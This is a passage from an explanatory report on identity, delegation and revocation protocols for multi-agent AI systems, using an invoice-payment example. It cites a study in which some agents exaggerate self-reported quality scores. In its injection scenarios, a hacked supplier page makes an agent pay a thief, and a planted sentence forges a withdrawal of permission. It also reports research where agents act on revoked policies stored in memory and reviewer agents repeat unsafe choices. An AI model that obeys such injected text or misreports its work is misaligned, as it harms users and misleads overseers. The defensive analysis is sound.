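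The completion block is the checking agent's own account of its work. A false statement in it would carry a valid signature, though an investigator could at least use that signature to identify which agent made the statement. AIP allows the delegating agent or an outside verifier to add a second signature after checking the result, but does not require one.

### How a holder can narrow a token

Any change to an ordinary signed token breaks its signature, so the assistant would have to ask the issuer for a narrower one. AIP avoids this by building its chains on Biscuit, an existing token format that lets the holder add restrictions:

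1. The issuer signs the first block, which contains a fresh public key, and gives the holder the matching private key along with the token.
2. To narrow the permission, the holder writes a block with a new restriction and another fresh public key, then signs it with the private key it received.
3. The holder passes on the token with the newest private key and withholds the older one.

The next agent can add another block, but it doesn't have the keys to alter or remove an earlier one. These one-time keys don't identify anybody, but AIP specifies that each agent signs its delegation block with its own key.

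Biscuit expresses restrictions as logical rules called checks. Following AIP's standard templates, the assistant's block would contain:

```
check if tool($t), ["pay_invoice"].contains($t);
check if budget($b), $b <= 48000;
```

A request must pass the checks in every block. If Cᵢ is the set of requests that pass the checks in block i, a token with blocks 0 to n allows only

C₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Adding a block can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it. The signatures stop an agent from deleting a check, but the payment service's software still has to evaluate the check correctly, so the restriction is only partly a cryptographic guarantee, though Prakash calls it one.

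Macaroons, which date from 2014, allow similar narrowing with a shared secret instead of public keys. The issuer uses its secret K to compute a code for the token's identifier. Whoever adds a condition cᵢ computes a new code from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC is a function whose output nobody can compute without the key, which here is the first value in the brackets. The holder passes on only the latest code, so the next agent can add a condition but can't recover the earlier code it would need to remove one.

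The recipient of a macaroon needs K to recompute the codes and check the token. Anyone with K can also issue a new token without conditions, so Ana's company would have to give the payment company the means to forge her permission. With Biscuit, the payment company needs only a public key, which cannot create signatures. Macaroons are a reasonable choice inside one company that trusts all its own services, though Prakash finds their conditions too simple for rules that combine, for example, a budget with a tool's parameters.

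### What AIP's tests measured

Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, according to Prakash's own measurements, and a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs with two agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of about 2.75 seconds. These figures show that the cryptography is fast enough, but everything ran on one computer, so they omit the time needed to fetch keys from other companies over a real network.

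Prakash also ran 600 attacks, and AIP rejected all of them. The attacks were of only six kinds, each repeated 100 times: using a forbidden tool, exceeding the permitted number of delegations, replaying an expired token, signing with the wrong key, altering a token and leaving the reason blank. Since the software applies fixed rules, repeating an attack adds little evidence, and the result is closer to six successful tests than to 600.

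Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks. The two they missed break rules that AIP introduces, one by exceeding the limit on delegations and the other by leaving the reason blank. The rule about reasons is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only that the field is not empty. Prakash has yet to compare AIP with a working OAuth system. None of the attacks changed the meaning of a task.

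RFC 8693, the OAuth token exchange standard, lets a token name the current actor with earlier actors nested inside, as Dalugoda (2026) points out in *HDP*. This contradicts one of Prakash's arguments against OAuth, that token exchange produces a new token "with no record of the original authorization chain". Prakash could still fairly object that the record is optional and that the agents do not sign it.

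### Five other designs

Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) does more to preserve the original request. Its token contains the principal's identity, a plain-language statement of what the principal authorised, and a list of steps in which each agent summarises its action. The first signature covers the principal's identity and the statement, and each later signature also covers all the steps before it. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session number can verify the whole token offline.

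Version 0.1 of HDP signs every step with the issuer's key. A signature therefore proves that the issuer recorded a step, but not that the agent named in it took part. Relying on the issuer's key also makes the chain awkward to extend across companies, because the checking agent would have to either ask Ana's company to sign its step or hold that company's private key, which would let it write a new permission in her name. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in version 0.2. HDP also leaves enforcement to other software, so a valid token can accompany a payment above Ana's limit.

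*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending a widely used login standard with a list of delegation steps. Each step records who delegated to whom, when, with what permissions, and which server confirmed it. The recipient must check that the agent receiving the task in one step is the one delegating it in the next, and that permissions never grow. These checks would expose a missing agent in the middle of a chain, but the list and the signatures on individual steps are both optional.

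The two designs treat an agent largely as one thing with one name. InterSAGE, by Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, separates its developer, its program code, the person who operates it and the setting in which it runs. A registry verifies all four and signs an identity card:

AIC = Sign_GAR(DID ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max)

AIC is the card, GAR the registry, DID the agent's identifier, K_pub its public key and S_max the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. The symbol ‖ joins the parts. If an agent creates a helper, the helper's permissions must be a subset of the agent's own. A thief who took over the checking company's account could not simply run different code under the old card.

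However, S_max describes the agent's general powers. An agent that pays invoices for hundreds of customers needs a large S_max, so Ana's limit would have to come from a narrower permission for this task. Every company would also have to trust the registry, or a group of registries that recognise one another.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) describes delegation contracts, which attach terms to a task. They are part of the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP) and can state an objective, a budget, a deadline and success criteria. An agent that does not support contracts carries out the task as if there were none, which the sixth requirement is meant to prevent. The delegating agent checks the budget and deadline only after it receives the result, too late to stop a payment. The success criteria are free text. The software records a limit on further delegation but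 does not enforce it.

The same paper gives a reason to verify more than names. Prakash simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated the quality of their work. Choosing the agent with the highest self-reported score gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for a random choice and 0.95 when the scores were true. The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much, and self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 simulated settings. Even so, Ana's assistant should not infer from a verified name that the checking agent is good at checking invoices.

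AGNTCY's task-based access control currently enforces less. Each agent has a signed badge that contains its A2A Agent Card, so a recipient can verify who published it. Administrators decide which tools the agent may call and which calls need a person's approval. The software checks these rules at every call, but they apply to the agent's work in general, so a rule that allows "pay_invoice" does not distinguish Ana's invoice from any other.

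AGNTCY proposes another token for that purpose, tied to the task number, the permitted action and a cryptographic key, so a thief could not use it without the key. A second proposed addition would let the assistant state in its A2A message which operation it wants. At present, the checking agent must infer this from the text, and a policy program has no operation name to check. The declaration could narrow but not expand what the assistant was already allowed to request, because otherwise an agent could give itself new powers by declaring them.

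### What exists and what is still a draft

| Proposal | What exists | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | Open-source software in Python and Rust | Prototype, tested on one computer |
| HDP | A software kit and integrations for MCP and an agent framework | Prototype and individual IETF draft |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | A written specification | One author's proposal |
| LDP contracts | Open-source software in Python and Rust | Prototype, tested mainly in simulation |
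| InterSAGE | An architecture | Proposal, with proofs and benchmarks still to come |
| AGNTCY | Agent badges and rules for tools | Released, but permissions tied to a task are a proposal |

Other identity systems are more mature but cover less. SPIFFE, which gives running programs short-lived certificates, is in production at Uber, Stripe and Netflix, according to Prakash. SPIFFE identifies the program that makes a call inside a company's infrastructure, but does not connect that identity to an A2A Agent Card or Ana's permission.

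Prakash found four IETF drafts on agent identity from early 2026. None combined all three of permissions that a holder can narrow, support for several protocols and a record of provenance, and one draft's authorisation section was still a placeholder. Individual drafts such as HDP have no official standing until a working group adopts them. The OAuth working group's draft on client identity has had more effect. It lets a program use a web address as its name and publish its keys there. AGNTCY notes that MCP's July 2026 specification recommends this method for programs that have not registered with a server.

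The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

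Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt. NIST says preventing confused deputies requires a combination of measures, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules. It acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every principle. The principles do not define a token format, so two companies could follow them and still be unable to read each other's permissions. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

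### A valid chain can carry the wrong task

Suppose the supplier's page has been hacked and the checking agent takes the thief's account number from it. It calls "pay_invoice" with that number and 480 euros. Under AIP, with the payment service also comparing the amount with the budget, the checks would give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signatures of Ana's company and the assistant | Valid |
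| Permitted tool | Yes, "pay_invoice" |
| Amount | 480 euros, within the limit |
| Number of delegations | One of at most two |
| Time | Before 15:00 |
| Reason for the delegation | Present |

The thief receives the money even though every label in the token arrives intact. The chain proves that Ana's company authorised the errand and that the assistant chose the checking agent. AIP's threat model excludes misuse of tools that an agent has permission to use.

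Rewriting can cause the same failure without an attacker. If Ana had written "Pay invoice 2207 only if the bank details are unchanged", the assistant could give the reason as "Check invoice 2207 and pay it". The assistant's signature would then cover the shortened sentence. Dalugoda accepts that HDP cannot detect a similar case, in which an agent records a genuine step with a summary that misstates what it was meant to do. A signature might make the error harder to spot if a later agent takes it as evidence that the summary is accurate.

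**Hashes of the original.** Ana's company could put a hash of her request in the authority block. The hash would be useful only if the assistant also forwarded the original request, so that the checking agent could confirm that nobody had changed it. HDP allows the same check by signing the full authorised statement. But a hash cannot show whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning, because "Pay invoice 2207" and "Settle invoice 2207" have unrelated hashes. A person or a model would have to compare the two texts, and the model could overlook the condition again.

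Hashes are more useful for documents. If the authority block contained a hash of the approved invoice, the checking agent's harness could reject an invoice that somebody had altered or swapped after approval. Ordinary code, rather than a model, could then read the account number from a fixed field in the verified file.

**Structured limits.** The company could also write the invoice number and the approved account into the token as separate checks:

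```
check if invoice($i), ["2207"].contains($i);
check if account($a), ["ACCOUNT_ON_INVOICE"].contains($a);
```

The payment service would compare these values with the call and refuse the thief's account number, whatever the agents had written to one another. This is the best protection for the errand, because the payee is fixed before any agent reads the page and a program can enforce the check. AIP's more flexible rules allow such checks, but its four standard templates cover only tools, budget, depth and time. The companies would also have to agree on what "invoice" and "account" mean.

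Somebody also has to turn Ana's sentence into those values. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) outlines a way to translate plain-language permissions into access rules that people can audit. If a model does the translation, it may drop a condition, as a summariser might. However, the translation happens before anybody signs the token, so Ana can compare the rules with her request.

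Some requests cannot be translated adequately into machine-readable rules. A program can check "no more than 500 euros" but not "pay if everything looks in order". AGNTCY's proposed token therefore limits the action, the resource and the task. The stated objective only helps the person who approves the request, since, according to AGNTCY, "nothing downstream can check a call against it".

**Renewed confirmation.** A fixed account number would also block the payment if the supplier had really changed banks. Somebody at Ana's company would then have to confirm the new number. Under HDP, Ana could issue a new token that refers to the old one, so an investigator could see how her permission had changed. AGNTCY's proposal would pause the task, send the request back through A2A and show her the specific action next to the objective she had delegated. Her answer would authorise only that action.

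The confirmation helps only if the screen shows Ana what she needs to check. AGNTCY's current notifications show the caller, the recipient and the tool. Ana would learn that the checking agent wants to use "pay_invoice" at the payment service, which she already expects, but she would not see the account number or where it came from. Her approval would also have to apply only to that number, as it does with Louck's single-use token.

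### Chains that expose everyone involved

When every recipient can verify the participants in a delegation chain, every recipient also learns who they are. The payment company would learn that Ana's company uses this checking company, and it would learn the purpose from the reasons that AIP requires. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that delegation chains can expose a company's structure and workflows, and that detailed agent identities let separate services track the same agent.

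Removing the names later is difficult because the signatures cover them. HDP tokens are not encrypted, so Dalugoda allows a company to delete the principal before forwarding a token. The first signature then no longer matches, and the token can serve only as an audit record. Token exchange is better for privacy, since the authorisation server can leave out details at each step, but the next company then has to trust the server about the details it left out.

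Dalugoda recommends an identifier with no meaning outside the issuing company, such as a random number in place of Ana's name. Her company would keep the record linking the number to her, and an investigator could ask for it. If her company reused the number, the payment company could still connect all her payments. A new number for each errand would prevent that, but would make it harder for the payment company to notice when activity on one employee's account became unusual. South and colleagues suggest a middle course, with separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and private life.

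None of this hides the companies themselves. In AIP, an agent's usual name includes its company's web domain, and the payment service needs that domain to find the key that verifies the agent's signature.

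## How can authority be withdrawn after it has been passed on?

The signatures in a delegation chain stay valid even if the principal changes their mind. Suppose Ana gives her assistant permission at 14:00 and discovers at 14:10 that the supplier has billed the same work twice. By then the checking agent and the payment tool may already hold tokens based on her permission, and telling the assistant to stop does not cancel those tokens. Revocation works only if every service that could act on the permission receives notice before acting.

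### Four things to withdraw

| Item to withdraw | Example | What should stop | What should continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's permission | She no longer wants invoice 2207 paid | All work on that invoice | Ana's other errands |
| An agent's identity | An attacker has taken over the checking agent | Everything that agent does, for any customer | Ana's permission, which another agent could use |
| One delegation | The assistant chose the wrong checking company | That company's work on the invoice | The assistant's own permission |
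| A stored statement of permission | A shared note says that Ana approved the supplier's new account | Any further use of the note | The record that the note existed |

Withdrawing the wrong item can interrupt other customers' payments or leave an attacker with access. If the checking company deactivated its agent because Ana had cancelled one invoice, it would also stop payments for its other customers. If an attacker had taken over the agent and Ana's company cancelled only her permission, the attacker could still use the other customers' permissions. The stored note needs separate treatment because it is not a token, and an agent may rely on it long after every token for the errand has expired.

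### Four mechanisms and their costs

The simplest method is to issue access tokens that expire quickly. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, describes access tokens that last 15 minutes or perhaps an hour. An agent that needs longer uses a refresh token to request new access tokens, and the issuer can refuse the next request. Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. A task that takes T minutes and uses n access tokens, each lasting L minutes, needs about nT/L of them. For an hour-long task with three tokens, that is 12 renewals if each token lasts 15 minutes and 180 if each lasts one minute.

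A service can instead ask the issuer at every use whether the token is still active. OAuth's standard for this is called token introspection. The answer is current, but every payment has to wait for it, and an outage at the issuer stops all payments. The issuer also learns where and when each token is used.

An issuer can publish a status list, which is a signed online file with one bit for each token. Each token contains its position in the file. A list for a million tokens is 125 kilobytes before compression. Services download the whole list every few minutes, so the issuer cannot tell which token they are checking. However, a service may act on a withdrawn permission until its next download.

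The issuer can also push a notice to the services concerned. OpenID's Shared Signals Framework defines signed messages for this purpose, including one that reports the end of a user's session. A notice can arrive within seconds, and none is needed unless authority is withdrawn. However, the sender has to know whom to notify. Ana's company knows the checking company, but it may never have heard of the payment company. If a notice gets lost, the token keeps working until it expires.

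Tokens that a recipient can verify offline, such as those of AIP and HDP, avoid this traffic but lose the protection it provides. Suppose the payment service last received information from Ana's company at 14:05. At 14:10, it has the same data whether or not Ana has since withdrawn her permission, so it must respond the same way in both cases. A better signature cannot remove this limit. The service must either obtain fresh information or risk receiving notice of the withdrawal too late or never.

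### Ten minutes into the errand

Suppose three tokens exist when Ana withdraws her permission at 14:10:

- the token for the checking agent, issued at 14:00 for 60 minutes, has 50 minutes left;
- the token for the payment tool, issued at 14:05 for 15 minutes, has 10 minutes left;
- the token with which the payment tool calls the bank, issued at 14:08 for five minutes, has three minutes left.

If r is the time left on a token and d is the longest delay before its recipient learns of the withdrawal, the token stays usable for at most

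min(r, d)

The table assumes that every issuer records the withdrawal at once, that services download status lists every five minutes, and that a pushed notice takes ten seconds.

| Mechanism | At the checking agent | At the payment tool | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Status list | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Pushed notice | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
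| Pushed notice that gets lost | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Asking the issuer at every use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One offline token for all three, valid until 15:00 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

If expiry is the only safeguard, authority can outlast the original token, because a token that is still valid can be exchanged for a new one. Just before 15:00, the checking agent could exchange its token for another 15-minute token for the payment tool. Just before that one expired, the payment tool could obtain another five-minute token for the bank. The bank might then accept a payment almost 70 minutes after Ana withdrew her permission (50 + 15 + 5), and almost 20 minutes after her original hour had ended. Issuers can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from, which brings the limit back to 50 minutes. They can also check for withdrawals at each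 exchange.

Even the bank's three minutes are a long time for a payment that takes seconds. A sensible compromise is to check with the issuer immediately before money moves and use less demanding methods for steps that only read data.

### Tasks that are already running

A service normally checks the token when a request arrives. If the payment tool accepted the call at 14:09 and is still working on it, revoking the token at 14:10 may not stop the payment.

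Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for such slow calls. The server returns a task number, and the client asks for the result later or sends a request to cancel. The server must acknowledge the cancellation request but does not have to stop the work, so the task may still finish normally. The client may delete its own records as soon as it has asked for cancellation. Deleting them would be a mistake for a payment, because the checking agent might never learn whether the money had been sent.

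A2A has a similar operation, CancelTask. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes it as applying only where an agent supports cancellation. Cancelling the A2A task at the checking agent does not by itself cancel the MCP task at the payment tool, so the bridge has to send a second request.

The order of these steps matters because cancelling also needs permission. MCP clients that use authorisation must send a valid token with every HTTP request. According to AGNTCY, A2A 1.0 requires an agent to check the caller's access before it acts on CancelTask. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the OAuth permissions that its own service requires for this operation. If Ana's company revoked the tokens first, the payment tool could reject the checking agent's request to cancel. The harness should cancel first, or keep a separate token that permits only cancelling the task and reading its status.

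### What MCP and A2A currently specify

Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules require a server to reject an invalid or expired token, but they do not define how the server learns that an issuer has revoked a token. The rules build on ten OAuth and OpenID documents, which do not include the standards for token revocation and introspection. A payment tool that checked only a token's signature, audience and expiry time could apparently follow the rules and still accept a revoked token.

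Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. For programs that cannot store a secret securely, it requires the issuer to replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen refresh token, but it gives Ana no way to withdraw authority. Tabata reviews six authorisation changes from July 2026. One documents how clients can request refresh tokens for long-running work, and none concerns revocation.

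In Zheng and colleagues' formal model of MCP, a credential stays valid after the session that used it closes, even when no attacker is involved. They classify this failure as a missing recommendation, not a breach of the protocol, because the specification only recommended limits on token lifetimes.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that MCP dropped sessions in July 2026, so that exact sequence can no longer occur. But a token still isn't tied to the end of the work it was for, and there is no longer a session close that could have triggered its revocation.

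A2A specifies even less. Its 2025 documentation leaves obtaining credentials outside the protocol, and Zheng and colleagues found no requirement to revoke them. Version 1.0 requires an access check on every operation, as AGNTCY explains, so an agent would refuse a request if its software had been notified of the withdrawal. But none of the six operations in the Agentic AI Foundation's comparison of A2A versions delivers that notice. Zheng and colleagues found weaknesses in how all five protocols they studied handle credentials, including ANP, which has built-in support for managing a token's lifetime.

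### Withdrawn permissions in memory

A company could revoke every token and still have the note in shared memory. Many memory systems use soft revocation, in which an update marks the old entry as invalid but does not delete it, so that auditors can reconstruct what the agent knew. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether this mark has any effect when an agent later searches the memory.

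Shen and colleagues gave five memory systems an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new policy that prohibited it. An agent then asked an ordinary question, received the text of the most similar entries, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers counted a revocation as enforced only if the search no longer returned the old policy. They ran ten trials of each combination of nine scenarios and nine models, which gave 810 decisions for each configuration.

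In one set of tests, they wrote the old policy into the store already marked as revoked. In another, they supplied plain text that described the change, and the system had to detect and record it:

| System | Old policy already marked as revoked | Change described in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it, ranked first | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0, default settings | Withheld it | Recorded none |
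| mem0, filter switched off | Returned it, ranked first | Recorded none |
| langmem | Deleted it | Recorded none |
| cognee | Deleted it | Recorded none |
| Zep | Could not accept an entry in this form | Recorded 6 of 9, but hid the mark from applications |

Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials when Graphiti returned the old policy and in 42.1% when mem0's filter was off. A filter that excluded marked entries reduced both rates to zero. The agents saw only the text of the two policies, without dates or status, so they could not tell which one applied. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the combined rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%.

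The claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong. The default filter in mem0 worked when the mark existed, and two other systems had deleted the old policy. The plain-text results are more worrying, because companies often announce changes in ordinary messages and no system recorded all of them.

The rate of unsafe actions also varied widely between scenarios, from zero for deleting audit logs to 94.4% for exporting personal data. In the scenario closest to Ana's errand, a withdrawn rule had let one operator transfer up to a million dollars, and agents followed it in only 3.9% of trials. The prompt explicitly prohibited the transfer, but Shen and colleagues attribute the low rate to the models' training, not to that prohibition. The researchers created all the scenarios themselves, so the rates do not predict how often an office assistant would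 make such a mistake.

Checking provenance would not catch this failure, because the old policy did come from the organisation. Similarly, Ana's approval of an account would still have a correct source label after she withdrew it.

### How a withdrawn permission comes back

A filter can also fail if an agent acts on the old policy and then records its decision, because the new entry has no revocation mark. Shen and colleagues stored such decisions directly in Graphiti and gave related tasks to further agents. Even with the filter on, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and two steps later the figure was 83.1%. When Graphiti's ordinary software processed the decisions instead, it kept only 22 of 358 as current entries, and the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether an application deliberately stores its agents' decisions.

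A second agent that reads the same memory is a poor check on the first. When the working agent chose the unsafe action, a reviewer given a separately worded question also chose it in 96.3% of runs. Without the stored decision, the reviewer still chose it in 81.7%. No agent acted unsafely when the filter covered every agent's reads.

In a further test, agents with decoy tools, including a command line, made a dangerous call in 17.2% of runs. The rate was the same when a safeguard at the tool refused dangerous commands, but fell to 2.2% when a filter removed the old policy from the agents' search results. The safeguard did not check whether anyone had authorised the call, so the result is not evidence against a payment tool that verifies Ana's current permission.

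Shen and colleagues also built a guard for stores with missing or hidden marks. It checks the returned entries for contradictions about the same subject and withholds the older entry. With mem0 and plain-text changes, no agent acted unsafely. With Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 old entries, and unsafe actions fell from 364 to 315 of 810. With Graphiti and cognee, it did slightly worse than no defence because it sometimes withheld valid entries.

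### What the protocols would need

These failures suggest five requirements for agent protocols.

**Each delegation could have its own identifier.** Ana's delegation to the assistant would have a different identifier from the assistant's delegation to the checking agent. Tokens, running tasks and memory entries would carry the identifiers of the delegations they depend on. A company could then withdraw one delegation without deactivating an agent or cancelling Ana's other errands.

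**Withdrawal that reaches everything derived from it.** Let D be the set of delegation identifiers in a token and R(t) the set of identifiers withdrawn by time t. A service should accept the token only if

D ∩ R(t) = ∅

If Ana withdraws the first delegation, every token that contains its identifier fails, but if the assistant withdraws the second, only the checking agent's branch fails. Biscuit, the format AIP builds its tokens on, already gives every block a revocation identifier that works this way, but the payment service still needs a current list of withdrawn identifiers. Each company could instead forward withdrawal notices to the next, but if one failed to do so, everyone after it would be uninformed.

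Each service should publish the longest time it may take to apply a withdrawal, so that the assistant can avoid a service that is too slow for a payment. The service also needs a rule for when it cannot check whether authority has been withdrawn. Refusing to pay means that an outage at the issuer delays legitimate payments, but this is usually a smaller loss than paying without the check, because the published maximum would then no longer hold.

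Ana should be able to withdraw her permission and everything based on it. The assistant should be able to withdraw what it delegated, and the checking company should control its own agent's identity. OAuth's revocation standard is too narrow for this because it lets a program revoke only the tokens issued to it. Ana's assistant could not use it to revoke the payment tool's token for the bank.

Authority can be withdrawn by **deleting or marking the memory entries that depend on it**. The store has to find the note about Ana's approval and the log entries and summaries based on it. Deleting them is safer for later agents but destroys evidence. Marking them preserves the evidence, but all agents' reads must then exclude marked entries by default. A log entry such as "Paid 480 euros to the supplier" can remain as history if the software never treats it as permission.

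### False and malicious withdrawals

If permissions are easy to withdraw, attackers can stop legitimate work by forging a withdrawal. If a hacked page contained the sentence "Ana has withdrawn her permission" and the assistant cancelled the errand, the supplier would not get paid. A forged withdrawal of the checking agent's identity would do more harm, because it would stop the work of all that agent's customers.

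Services should therefore verify that a withdrawal comes from somebody entitled to make it. They can still suspend a payment on weaker evidence while they ask Ana, because a short delay does less harm than a transfer to a thief. Suspensions should end after a fixed time or a confirmation, because an attacker could otherwise block a payment indefinitely with unverified claims.

This reasoning fails when the withdrawn item is a restriction. Cancelling the rule "Never pay a new account without confirmation" gives agents more power, so it should require the same authority as granting a permission. An early version of Shen and colleagues' guard removed a restriction by accident. It used the order of search results to decide which of two conflicting policies was older. When the store supplied no dates, the guard withheld the current prohibition and kept the old permission, and the rate of unsafe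 actions rose from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both policies and reports the conflict when it cannot determine which is older.

The recorded time of a withdrawal can also be false. If Ana's company could backdate her withdrawal to 14:05, it could claim that a payment made at 14:09 was unauthorised and demand the money back. The payment service should therefore keep signed proof of the token's status at the time of payment. A withdrawal should also leave the earlier delegation records in place.
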